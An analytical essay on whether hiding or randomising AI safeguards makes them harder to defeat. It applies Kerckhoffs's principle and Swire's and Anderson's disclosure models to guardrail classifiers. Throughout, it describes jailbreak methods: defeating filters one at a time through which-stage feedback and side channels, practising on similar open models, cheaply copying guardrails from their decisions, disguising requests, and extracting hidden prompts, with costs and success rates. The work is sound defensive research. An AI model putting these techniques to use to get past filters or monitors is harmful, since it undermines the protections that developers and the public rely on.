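# Whether secrecy and unpredictability improve the robustness of AI safeguards

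## AI safeguards, their attackers and what can be kept from them

AI safeguards are measures developers use to try to stop a language model from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing users' accounts. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI describe some of these measures in public but keep many details secret. Security engineers have long asked whether such secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat. A related question is whether unpredictability helps. The answers to both depend on who is attacking, what the developer hides, and what "harder to defeat" means.

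### The path of one request

When a user asks a commercial chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen, the model reads the request after a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that it gives more weight than anything the user types. A developer can use the system prompt to rule out whole subjects in plain words, and can rewrite it in minutes. But the prompt is only text, so it works only as far as the model follows it.

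The next safeguard is the input classifier, a type of guardrail classifier, which is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It will probably catch the pathogen question if the user asks it openly, but it does less well when the harm is not visible in the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the company's own filters, describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a question through a harmless-looking computer program for the model to put together.

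If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. A trained refusal can draw on everything the model can infer from the conversation, so it may catch a disguise that a small filter misses. However, attacks on the model's refusals are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report by UK AISI, the British government institute that tests AI models by attacking them. Refusals are improving. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve of those jailbreaks for the other layers to stop.

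The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. It catches disguised questions that produce plain-language answers, but it can miss answers in code. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got models to call dangerous chemicals by innocent names, which a filter cannot detect if it never receives the question. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) tested both designs and found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, though a count of 2 makes the ratio uncertain. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run. The production version therefore checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, which takes very little computation,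 and passes only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier.

Account monitoring examines many requests together, often after the fact, and can lead to a warning or a closed account. It cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can identify someone who has triggered the filters hundreds of times in a few hours.

A developer could stop far more attacks by blocking everything doubtful. The reason not to lies in how classifiers decide. Each produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system blocks. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the rule for a system with two filters roughly like this: the user receives the model's answer m(q) to a query q only if

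f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out,

where the f's are the scores of the input and output classifiers and the t's are their thresholds. Lower thresholds stop more attacks. They also produce more false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. McKenzie and colleagues let their test systems refuse 15% of harmless queries and concede that this is far too high for most real uses. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month's trial, and OpenAI still warned its customers that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A commercial safeguard has to let nearly everything through, and attackers work in the room this leaves them.

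### Attacks and attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Getting one such answer may matter little, because serious misuse tends to take many questions. Testers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, reusable methods that each work on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of UK AISI's red team, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe.

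Studies set different thresholds for "most". Cunningham and colleagues define it as a majority of the target questions, but their headline claim concerns attacks that get answers to all eight questions in their test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the testers used.

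In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in text the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the instruction makes the model work against the user's task. McKenzie and colleagues mention leaks of sensitive information as one result when the model is an agent, meaning it can act through other software. The attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's provider, though he may well use one to rehearse, so account monitoring provides less evidence.

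Attackers also differ in how they respond to failure. An adaptive attacker changes method to suit the particular defence. Timm and colleagues similarly distinguish static attacks, whose wording does not depend on how the target responds, from dynamic ones, which query the target repeatedly and change with the results. They tested only static attacks, because dynamic ones cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is weak evidence about how either model would fare against an adaptive attacker, and they write that it does not guarantee security.

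Attackers also differ in how much access they have. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and observe responses, from white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and architecture. There are many levels of access in between. McKenzie and colleagues also consider whether an attacker can deal with each stage of the safeguards separately. An attacker may be unable to query the filters directly but still able to tell which one blocked him, which they say was true for anyone using Claude Opus 4 through its API. Some providers also return numerical scores for the words a model produces, or offer a moderation filter that anyone can query by itself. The attack in UK AISI's report used the least information, only whether each attempt had been blocked.

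### Hidden, random and changing safeguards

Discussions of keeping information from attackers often conflate three properties, though each can occur without the others. Design secrecy means that the developer doesn't reveal to attackers how a safeguard is built, trained or configured. A randomised safeguard can decide differently on the same input from one request to the next. A moving-target defence changes its configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Design secrecy has the worst reputation of the three because of Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographers' rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

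If a company keeps a classifier's parameters, training data and threshold secret but runs it unchanged for a year, the same prompt will still get the same verdict every time. An attacker who gets through in January can therefore get through with the same words in December.

Now take a filter with published code that makes several copies of each prompt, alters a few characters in each at random, and blocks the prompt if most of the copies look harmful. The only thing an attacker does not know is how the dice will fall. A borderline prompt may fail at noon and pass a minute later. (Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, call filters that alter their inputs "dynamic", which has nothing to do with change over time.)

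A public blocklist that is updated weekly may stop a trick that worked last week, even though anyone can read the list and its verdicts don't vary between updates. Developers do something similar with jailbreaks. OpenAI reruns the attacks from earlier testing periods to make sure that Astra resists them, and Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely.

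Real systems mix these properties, and an outsider can mistake one for another. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. Two people who send the same prompt may then get different answers. The difference could look random to them, but it comes from a rule that depends on a fact they cannot see. An attacker may get past a random decision by sending the same prompt again, but this doesn't work against a hidden rule, so he has to find out what the rule responds to. After an update he may have to start his search over.

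### What can be hidden, and from whom

A developer can choose which parts of a safeguard to keep secret. Cunningham and colleagues published how Anthropic's production system fits together, including the weights, 0.55 and 0.45, that it uses to average its two scores, but they did not publish the trained classifiers.

| What a developer can hide | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture: which checks exist, and in what order | Aim at the weakest check, or build a copy to practise on |
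| Training data | Look for subjects and disguises that the data leave out |
| Prompts given to the model or to a classifier | Word a request to fit the exceptions |
| Thresholds | Work out how far a disguise must lower the score |
| Scores | Tell whether one failed attempt came closer than another |
| Which stage blocked a request | Defeat the checks one at a time |

Scores and the name of the stage that blocked a request are feedback, which a system gives or withholds with each reply. Architecture, training data, prompts and thresholds are facts about the design, which an attacker may learn from a publication or a leak, or infer.

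The developer also chooses whom to hide each item from. Casual users rarely look past the refusal message, so nearly all of this is secret from them whether or not anyone tries to hide it. Skilled attackers can send thousands of requests and infer a lot from the replies. Testers imitate attackers but usually have less time, so a developer may compensate by giving them privileges that no attacker has. For example, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 from accounts that were exempt from bans. A regulator can read documents in confidence without having to attack anything, so a developer can hide a threshold from the public but share it with the state. Attackers can keep secrets too, as UK AISI did when it withheld its code, its attack strings and some details of its algorithm so that others could not easily copy the attack.

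### Two measures of robustness

The yes-or-no measure is whether any attack succeeds, and by it the safeguards' record is poor. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. Reports that testers found none deserve some caution. In Anthropic's bounty programme for an intermediate version of its filters, no participant produced a single attack that got the model to answer every target question in full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

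The cost measure is what a successful attack takes in queries, money, skill and closed accounts. UK AISI's results are more encouraging on this measure. Its testers broke two systems released six months apart. The earlier one took an expert 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, about forty times as long. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and this comparison suggests why. The ten minutes went into finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours went into inventing a new one. If the inventor publishes the new attack, then until the developer fixes the flaw, the next attacker needs only something like ten minutes.

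Dollar costs also mislead because they can leave out much of what an attack requires, so similar costs don't show that safeguards are equally weak. Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. UK AISI's automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and past OpenAI's for about $210. The $330 covers only running the attack, which took 660,000 queries. It does not cover the months of research that went into the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with UK AISI's help. Nor does it cover the accounts that OpenAI, at least, would likely have closed along the way. Partly because of such closures, *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes counting calls to the target model rather than money or computing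 time. Every black-box attack needs these calls, and providers limit them with quotas, warnings and suspensions.

The most common figure in research papers, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack works. One can't use it to answer either question without also knowing how many tries the attacker had. It also may not reflect the quality of the answers the attacker got. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that evade filters to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is meant to account for such things. It grades a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, according to Tom's Hardware's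 *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

Hiding information from an attacker can greatly raise the cost of an attack without making it impossible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system has an input filter and an output filter, and each request costs one cent. One disguise in a hundred gets past the input filter and, independently, one in a hundred gets past the output filter. If the refusal message names the filter that blocked the request, an attacker can work on one filter at a time. He needs about 100 tries for each, which cost about $2 in total. If the message says only "request blocked", he has to find both disguises in the same request. His chance per try is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, so he should expect to make about 10,000 tries, costing $100. If the provider closes an account after every 50 blocked requests, he will also need about 200 accounts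 instead of four.

Hiding one small fact multiplies the average number of requests an attacker needs by fifty. An attacker who gives up after 500 requests would succeed about 96% of the time with the informative messages and about 5% of the time without them. But every disguise that worked before still works, so an attacker can still get through by searching for longer or by obtaining a successful prompt from someone who has already found one.

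Whether secrecy and unpredictability make safeguards more robust depends on which of these measures of robustness is used. Hiding the message left the same disguises working, but it may have stopped most attackers. The value of the fiftyfold increase depends on the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. Against bored users, it gives a developer most of what they could want. But where a single success could kill thousands of people, the main concern is a patient attacker with money, who will not be stopped by having to spend $100.

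## Kerckhoffs's principle and the arguments for and against a hidden design

The best-known argument against relying on a hidden design comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs about how French army commanders should encipher their telegrams. Kerckhoffs wrote that a few people who exchange letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious trick, but that an army needs one system that many officers can use for years, and they can't change their arrangements whenever they like.

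Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a system. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the officers can remember the key without written notes and change it at will. He also wanted the system to be unbreakable in practice, to suit the telegraph, to need only one operator and to be easy to use under strain.

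Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping tables, codebooks and machines secret, not the key. If many officers carry a codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement, so an army can trust a secret system only to its most senior commanders. He mentions a Spaniard who stole Marshal Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. He wanted military schools to teach the army's cipher openly, and he didn't mind if neighbouring countries copied it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle more briefly as "The enemy knows the system", according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a reference page at Tel Aviv University.

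Neither version obliges anyone to publish a design. An army can have a system that doesn't need secrecy and keep it secret anyway.

### The argument for relying on a key

Kerckhoffs's reasons, with what cryptographers have added since, make an argument like this:

1. Designs leak.
2. A leaked design is costly to replace.
3. A key, meaning a short random secret that one can replace without redesigning the system, is cheap to replace, and one can calculate how hard it is to guess.
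4. So security should rest on the key.

A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried a trillion per second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one.

But a large number of keys protects a message only if the attacker has no shortcut. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, yet Kerckhoffs shows how to read such messages without trying any of them. The most common sign usually stands for E, a codebreaker can work out a few more letters from the short words, and one line of text is generally enough. Cryptographers trust modern ciphers largely because many people who knew the whole design have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

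Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in a long campaign. Some officers argued that a weak cipher would do, because wartime orders matter for only three or four hours and the army could keep changing the key. He replied that some messages, such as those from a besieged town, stay important for longer, and that an enemy who had broken one message could instantly read every other message in the same key. Software has since made changing keys much easier.

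### Whether a classifier's weights are a key

The first premise is weaker for a guardrail classifier than it was for an army cipher. A codebook had to travel with the officers who used it, but a company that runs its own chatbot can keep the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on a few servers, where only an intruder or a member of staff could copy them. Other facts about a classifier are harder to keep secret. Anthropic published the architecture of its own, and anyone with an account can study how the filters behave. A developer that releases a filter for other companies to run faces the same problem as the army, because copies of the filter leave its control.

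The second premise, that a design is hard to replace, is also weaker for AI safeguards. A developer can change a threshold in minutes. Retraining takes computing time and new checks for false positives, but it doesn't require delivering new equipment to every user, as replacing a military cipher machine would. Changing the architecture takes longer than retraining.

So far this favours secrecy, but the third premise is a problem because a classifier doesn't seem to contain anything that works like a key. The weights are the obvious candidate, since they are secret, the developer can replace them, and they have an astronomical number of possible settings. But an attacker doesn't have to guess the weights if he can find one disguise that scores below the threshold, as UK AISI's automated attack did without seeing any scores. The number of possible weights is therefore as poor a guide to the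 difficulty of an attack as the number of keys was for the letter-swapping cipher.

Nobody knows another way to calculate that difficulty. A developer can hire attackers and count how often they succeed, but the count applies only to those attackers and the methods they tried. Anthropic's testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, but this does not show that the next attacker would need anywhere near 100,000 queries to find one.

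Replacing a classifier's weights also does less than replacing a key. A new random key is unrelated to the old one, so an attacker who learned the old key has to start over. A retrained classifier usually has the same purpose and much the same training data as the old one, so it may well have the same weaknesses. How often it does is an empirical question, but some weaknesses come from the architecture, and new weights can't fix those. Attackers exploited one such weakness by using innocent names for chemicals, and Anthropic responded by changing the design to the exchange classifier.

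In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights are more like the codebook than the key. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, give a more general reason why his distinction fits AI badly. In ordinary security engineering, engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but an AI system's behavior depends largely on its training data, so an analyst can learn very little from the untrained design.

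A threshold isn't a key either, because it is a single number that the developer can't choose at random. Most values would block far too many harmless requests or let almost everything through. Some defences add a small secret that the developer can replace, such as a random marker around untrusted text, but the classifier's decision still doesn't depend on a key.

A developer therefore can't follow Kerckhoffs's advice by making a classifier's security depend on a key. It can still heed his warning by asking how well the classifier would hold up against someone who knew the whole design. Every classifier would do badly on this test by the standards of cryptography. That is a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing its design.

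### Secrecy as an extra layer

Hall and colleagues favour openness, but they accept that hiding a design can help. If a developer builds the best safeguards it can and then says nothing about them, attackers have to work out how the system operates before they can exploit its flaws. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which they call risky at best and a source of false security at worst.

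Secrecy as an extra layer adds almost nothing in cryptography, but it may help a good deal with a classifier. Suppose that hiding something makes an attack take fifty times as much work. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, this is like adding about six bits to the key, which a designer can do easily. The developer of a classifier has no key to lengthen instead. UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost $330, and if secrecy multiplied that by fifty, the attack would cost $16,500. That would deter many people, though not a well-funded group.

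The protection that secrecy adds can also disappear suddenly. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gives an example in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*. Banks protected cash-machine customers' PINs with special processors that had been around since the 1980s. Some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the payments industry took any interest in them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

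Obscurity may have protected the banks for well over a decade, but the flaws were there all that time, and there were few outsiders who might have warned the banks about them. A developer that replaces its classifier every few months has less to lose from the sudden discovery of a flaw than a bank with thousands of installed cash machines, provided the new classifier doesn't share the old one's flaws.

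### How often attackers can try

A wartime poster warned that "loose lips sink ships," while programmers often say that "there is no security through obscurity." Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to work out when each slogan is right.

Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. It can also help defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Swire puts these two effects in a grid:

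| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: disclose with care | Military: keep it secret |
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: it hardly matters |

Placing a system in the grid requires knowing how much attackers could find out without disclosure, which Swire says depends on whether they can attack repeatedly. A hidden pit may stop an army that attacks once, but it does little against enemies who can come back the next day. The value of hiding a defence depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks.

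A hypothetical example shows how these factors combine. Suppose each attacker falls into the pit once and then walks round it. If a hundred attackers each try a hundred times and never share what they learn, the pit stops 100 of 10,000 attacks, or 1%. If the first victim warns everyone else, it stops only one attack. But if only three people ever attack, once each, and they don't communicate, the pit stops all three attacks.

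A public chatbot gets far more attacks than a filter that a company has built to catch prompt injections in the emails its own AI assistant reads. The company's filter may receive a handful of hostile emails in a year. Each attack on the chatbot also costs almost nothing. In UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's filters, a query cost about a twentieth of a cent.

Attackers also learn more from the chatbot, since its users can see whether it has blocked them. Someone who sends a hostile email usually hears nothing back and can't tell whether the filter caught it, the assistant ignored it or nobody opened it. In a review of the model, the security writer Adam Shostack said it is hard to quantify how much attackers learn from an attack, and Swire agreed that this is often the case. The model is therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how long a secret will last.

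Thousands of people are interested in a working chatbot jailbreak, and some of them will post it, but few outsiders care about a trick that works on one company's email filter. This changes if the company bought its filter from a supplier, because attackers can buy the same product and practise on it. For much the same reason, Swire includes mass-market software among the defences for which secrecy works badly.

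The chatbot does better than the email filter on the last factor, because its provider sees the attacks, employs people to study them and can change the chatbot's filter for every user at once. The email filter may run unchanged for years. Aitel (2004), a security researcher who thought Swire's comparison with physical security was wrong, observed that people may not know whether anyone has hacked them today. If an injected instruction copies a file unnoticed, the company may have no reason to change anything, so the attacker can use the instruction again.

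On balance, hiding the design should protect the email filter much more than the chatbot, at least while few people attack the filter. But a chatbot's provider can partly control the first two factors. It can reduce the number of attempts by closing accounts, and reduce what attackers learn by saying less when it blocks them. Both steps make a hidden design more useful.

The debate about AI safeguards tends to neglect the conditions under which Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most: many third parties need the information, there is no way to tell only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. None of these conditions fits a hosted chatbot very well, because one company runs the filter and can fix it without telling anybody. In this respect Anthropic is closer to an army than to an open-source project. It could still gain from outsiders who find flaws, and other developers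 could gain by copying its filters.

In a later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), Swire argues that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely separate questions, whether disclosure helps security and whether it helps competitors. A company may hide a classifier to keep rivals from copying it, even if hiding it does nothing to stop attackers. Companies' decisions to keep their safeguards secret are therefore poor evidence that the secrecy protects anyone.

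### Whether openness helps both sides equally

If publishing a design makes flaws easier to find, it should help both those who fix them and those who exploit them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argues that these two effects cancel exactly under ideal conditions.

He starts from a model of software testing. Testers try a program at random, and the chance that they still haven't found bug i after t tests is e^(−E_i t), so a bug with a large E_i tends to turn up early. They remove each bug as they find it. After a long period of testing, the chance that the next test produces a failure is roughly

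E ≈ K/t,

where K depends on how good the program was to begin with. Twice as much testing gives a program that fails half as often.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times as hard to find. Anderson's later paper cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, the attackers' chance of success per attempt falls to K/(λt). But if the testers had to work without the code as well, they have done the equivalent of only t/λ open tests and have left more bugs behind. The attackers' chance is then

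(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

which is what it would have been with everything in the open.

Anderson's result holds if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, if the bugs are independent and similar in kind, if people find them at random, and if the developer fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. His derivation also assumes that fixed bugs don't come back. He doesn't claim that real systems match this ideal, but offers the result as a way to find out which departures from it matter.

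One departure is that a developer can test its classifier with full access while attackers have none. Anderson's formula can be extended to this case. Let T_in be the amount of testing by insiders and T_out the amount by outsiders. The attackers' chance is K/(T_in + T_out) if the design is open and K/(λT_in + T_out) if it is closed. With λ = 5 and testing split equally, attackers succeed a third as often against the closed system. To make up for this, opening the design would have to increase outside testing fivefold. If insiders do only 1% of the testing, however, secrecy reduces the attackers' chance by only about 4%. Anderson thought this was the usual situation for commercial software, where tens of thousands of trial users soon do more testing than a few dozen staff. Whether it holds for classifiers depends on how much useful testing outsiders do, and secrecy may discourage that testing.

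The assumption about repairs also looks doubtful. A programmer can often remove a bug by correcting a few lines, but a developer who retrains a classifier on examples of a jailbreak may block those examples and miss a slightly different version, or may weaken the classifier somewhere else. K/t would then stop falling at some point, however many people look for flaws.

An adaptive attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt rather than searching at random, so feedback may matter more than the hours spent. As a result, λ could differ greatly between attackers and testers even when both have the same access to the design.

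The value of hiding a classifier's design probably depends mainly on whether its weaknesses are independent. Anderson describes an extreme case in which they are, a system with a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one of them and can expect to find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, which leaves a 99.9% chance that the attacker's bug isn't among them. Publishing the design of such a system would speed up the attacker and do little for the defender. A classifier might be in roughly this position because there are endless ways to disguise a request in ordinary language.

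On the other hand, many disguises seem to exploit the same few weaknesses. Anthropic aimed its exchange classifier at a whole family of attacks, and the rate of serious vulnerabilities roughly halved. If weaknesses come in families, a report about one attack can lead to a repair that stops many, which makes outside scrutiny much more useful. But an attacker who finds one weakness in a family can also quickly find others, as happened to the banks. The published results don't show whether most weaknesses are related or separate, though the halving suggests that families exist and that many separate weaknesses remain.

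Anderson's result describes the long run, but timing also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* examines the shorter-term effects of announcing a flaw in ordinary software to everyone at once instead of telling the vendor first. According to a summary on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, the researchers used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. The total number of attacks was about the same either way, but after a public announcement the attacks began earlier, spread more widely and ended earlier. Because the study covers disclosed flaws rather than disclosed designs, it supports Anderson only by analogy. It does suggest that the harm can change even when the total number of attacks doesn't, which matters if the first few successful attacks on a safeguard could be the worst.

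### What AI developers can learn from computer security

Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI from the history of computer security, one of which concerns what developers should say about their systems. Security engineers write a threat model, which describes what the system protects, against whom and under what conditions, and which threats it doesn't cover. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have made progress on positive guarantees but say much less about the gaps. With a good threat model for a classifier, a business customer might learn that the filter should stop casual misuse but not an expert who can spend a month on it, though attackers would also learn where to look for weaknesses.

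Outsiders find flaws if developers let them. RSA, a company that sold encryption, offered prizes for breaking its system, and researchers eventually claimed some of them. Many companies now pay for reports of flaws. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt similar practices, and they complain that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the necessary research. They describe a custom in which researchers tell the developer privately, allow some time for a repair and only then publish.

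Most people can't assess an encryption system, but they rely on one whenever they type in a card number. Hall and colleagues think that open scrutiny by experts gives people some grounds for trusting it. This is a reason for openness even where it doesn't affect attackers.

Their best example is the history of anonymous data. Companies and governments used to remove names from sensitive records and publish the rest, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers then identified people in data from AOL and Netflix. The published attacks persuaded organisations to be more careful, and related research led to differential privacy, a mathematical definition that allows exact calculations about some of the risks. Privacy researchers thus gained a way to calculate the strength of a protection, at least partly through open research. Jailbreak research has no general equivalent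 yet, but this history is a reason to think that openness could eventually provide one for classifiers, and so supply the part of Kerckhoffs's argument that they lack.

Hall and colleagues admit that the parallel with security is imperfect. AI systems, including guardrails, often depend on a measure that stands in for what the developer wants, and people who know the measure can game it. An attacker who knew exactly what a classifier scores as harmful could write a request that keeps the harm but lowers the score. In the full version of *The Pitfalls*, they say they know of no good analogue in security research, where publishing a system's details doesn't by itself make it less useful.

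The AI researcher Sam Marks, citing an essay by Jeff Kaufman, has raised a stronger objection to disclosure by asking whether AI should follow the approach of biosecurity instead of computer security. Software engineers can usually repair a flaw after someone reports it, so disclosure harms them for a while and then helps. A biologist who publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous can't expect anyone to repair the human body. If the flaws in AI systems are similarly hard to fix, each disclosure gives attackers a lasting advantage with little benefit to defenders.

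This objection is strongest against publishing working attacks and weaker against publishing the general design of a hosted classifier, which the developer can at least update for everyone in a day. But an update that blocks a particular jailbreak may not remove the underlying weakness, and Anthropic's exchange classifier, a deeper repair, still left some serious vulnerabilities. The custom of waiting for a repair before publishing works well when a repair exists, but otherwise the researcher who found the flaw has to choose between keeping it secret indefinitely and publishing something the developer can't fix. Computer security's usual practice gives little guidance on that choice.

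## How outsiders learn about a hidden safeguard, and how that can be limited

A hidden classifier still has to run on whatever users send, and each reply gives an attacker a little evidence about its design. An attacker who has a model similar to the developer's can also learn a good deal without sending anything. Hiding the design protects the developer only to the extent that these methods are slow, expensive or easy to notice.

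### Finding out which stage blocked a request

McKenzie and colleagues built their own safeguarded system to see how much an attacker could do with little information. They added an input filter and an output filter to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Each filter was a copy of Google's Gemma 2 whose prompt included a few worked examples. The best existing attack they tried, which persuasively rewords each request up to 40 times, got nothing past the filters on a set of plainly dangerous questions.

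In their own attack, they could see which stage had blocked each request, though not the filters' scores, so they could defeat the stages one at a time. The best of their four finished attacks got fully harmful answers to 71% of the questions, still with 40 rewordings each. The work took 507 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, which would cost about $1,500 at a hypothetical rental price of $3 an hour. Knowing the stage doesn't explain the whole rise from 0% to 71%, because the earlier attack didn't adapt to the filters.

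Claude Opus 4's API revealed which stage had blocked a request. GPT-5 didn't, but McKenzie and colleagues report that an attacker could infer the stage from side channels, which are unintentional clues such as response time. They found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the components separately.

They advise making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal even when a classifier did the blocking. They also suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one of them has flagged it, so that outsiders learn nothing from the timing. The first measure takes little compute, but the second could take a lot, because Anthropic would have to run its larger classifier on every exchange instead of only on suspicious ones. Anthropic could add a delay instead, but honest users would then wait longer too.

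### Practising on a similar model

An attacker who can't tell the stages apart can practise on his own system and hope that his attacks transfer, meaning that they also work on the target. Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) note in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that this happens with image classifiers even when they were trained on different data.

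McKenzie and colleagues tested whether an attack developed on a practice system would work on the target. They built the practice filters from Qwen3, whereas the target's filters used Gemma 2, and gave the practice filters a much simpler prompt. They had full access to the practice filters, including the scores. The attack succeeded on 33% of the dangerous questions when they used it on the target. It took only 15 hours of chip time and 40 queries to the target per question.

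The two attacks differed in their methods and number of attempts, so the drop in success from 71% to 33% can't be attributed to hiding the stage alone. The researchers also chose the best transferred attacks by checking them against individual components of the target, which a real attacker in this position couldn't do. They say the attacker could test combinations on the whole system instead, but that would take more queries. They add that the transferred attack wouldn't work against an output filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. The 33% result shows that transfer between different filters is possible, but it is a poor estimate of the risk to a commercial system.

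Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), who describe UK AISI's automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, are more sceptical of transfer. They observe that attacks relying on it alone perform poorly even on fairly simple tasks, such as making an image classifier give one particular wrong label. They also know of no transferred attack that produced a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers or GPT-5's input monitor on the biological questions these were meant to block.

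An attack presumably transfers better when the system attackers practice on is similar to the target, and a developer has some control over that similarity. If a company builds its secret filter on a popular open model, attackers already have much of what they need to practice. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their safeguard models or close relatives of them, either as downloads or as public moderation services. They also recommend training filters on private data or starting from a base model that isn't public.

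### Copying a guardrail from its decisions

An attacker who has no similar model can try to make one. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained imitations of the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They started from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections. They needed only ordinary access to each chatbot and less than $85 in fees.

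Their headline result, a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. It does not measure how often the imitation and the original gave the same verdict on requests. In a more relevant test, the imitations correctly classified prompts as malicious or harmless 84% to 90% of the time, but missed 15% to 27% of the malicious ones.

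Other figures suggest that the imitations were fairly loose. Meta's LlamaGuard rated the toxicity of responses to jailbreak prompts at 0.025 for ChatGPT and 0.201 for its imitation. The imitations may also have learned the main model's judgement more than the behaviour of any separate filter, because the chatbot being imitated scored their answers during training.

The experiments don't test whether jailbreaks developed on the imitation work on the original, which is what matters to an attacker. But an imitation may not have to be very accurate to be useful, since McKenzie and colleagues had some success with practice filters that they hadn't trained to imitate the target. At $85, copying a guardrail is cheap enough that an attacker could try it without much confidence that it would help.

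Yao and colleagues suggest watching for patterns of probing, giving less informative replies to suspicious requests, and changing the guardrail's policy over time. They didn't test any of these countermeasures.

### Extracting hidden prompts

A hidden system prompt is easier to steal than a classifier's weights because it is part of the model's text input, which the model can repeat. In February 2023, a Stanford student needed only access to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to get it to recite its confidential instructions within days of its launch. An attacker can't be sure that a recited prompt is genuine, because models sometimes produce false output, but he can ask in several ways and check whether the answers match.

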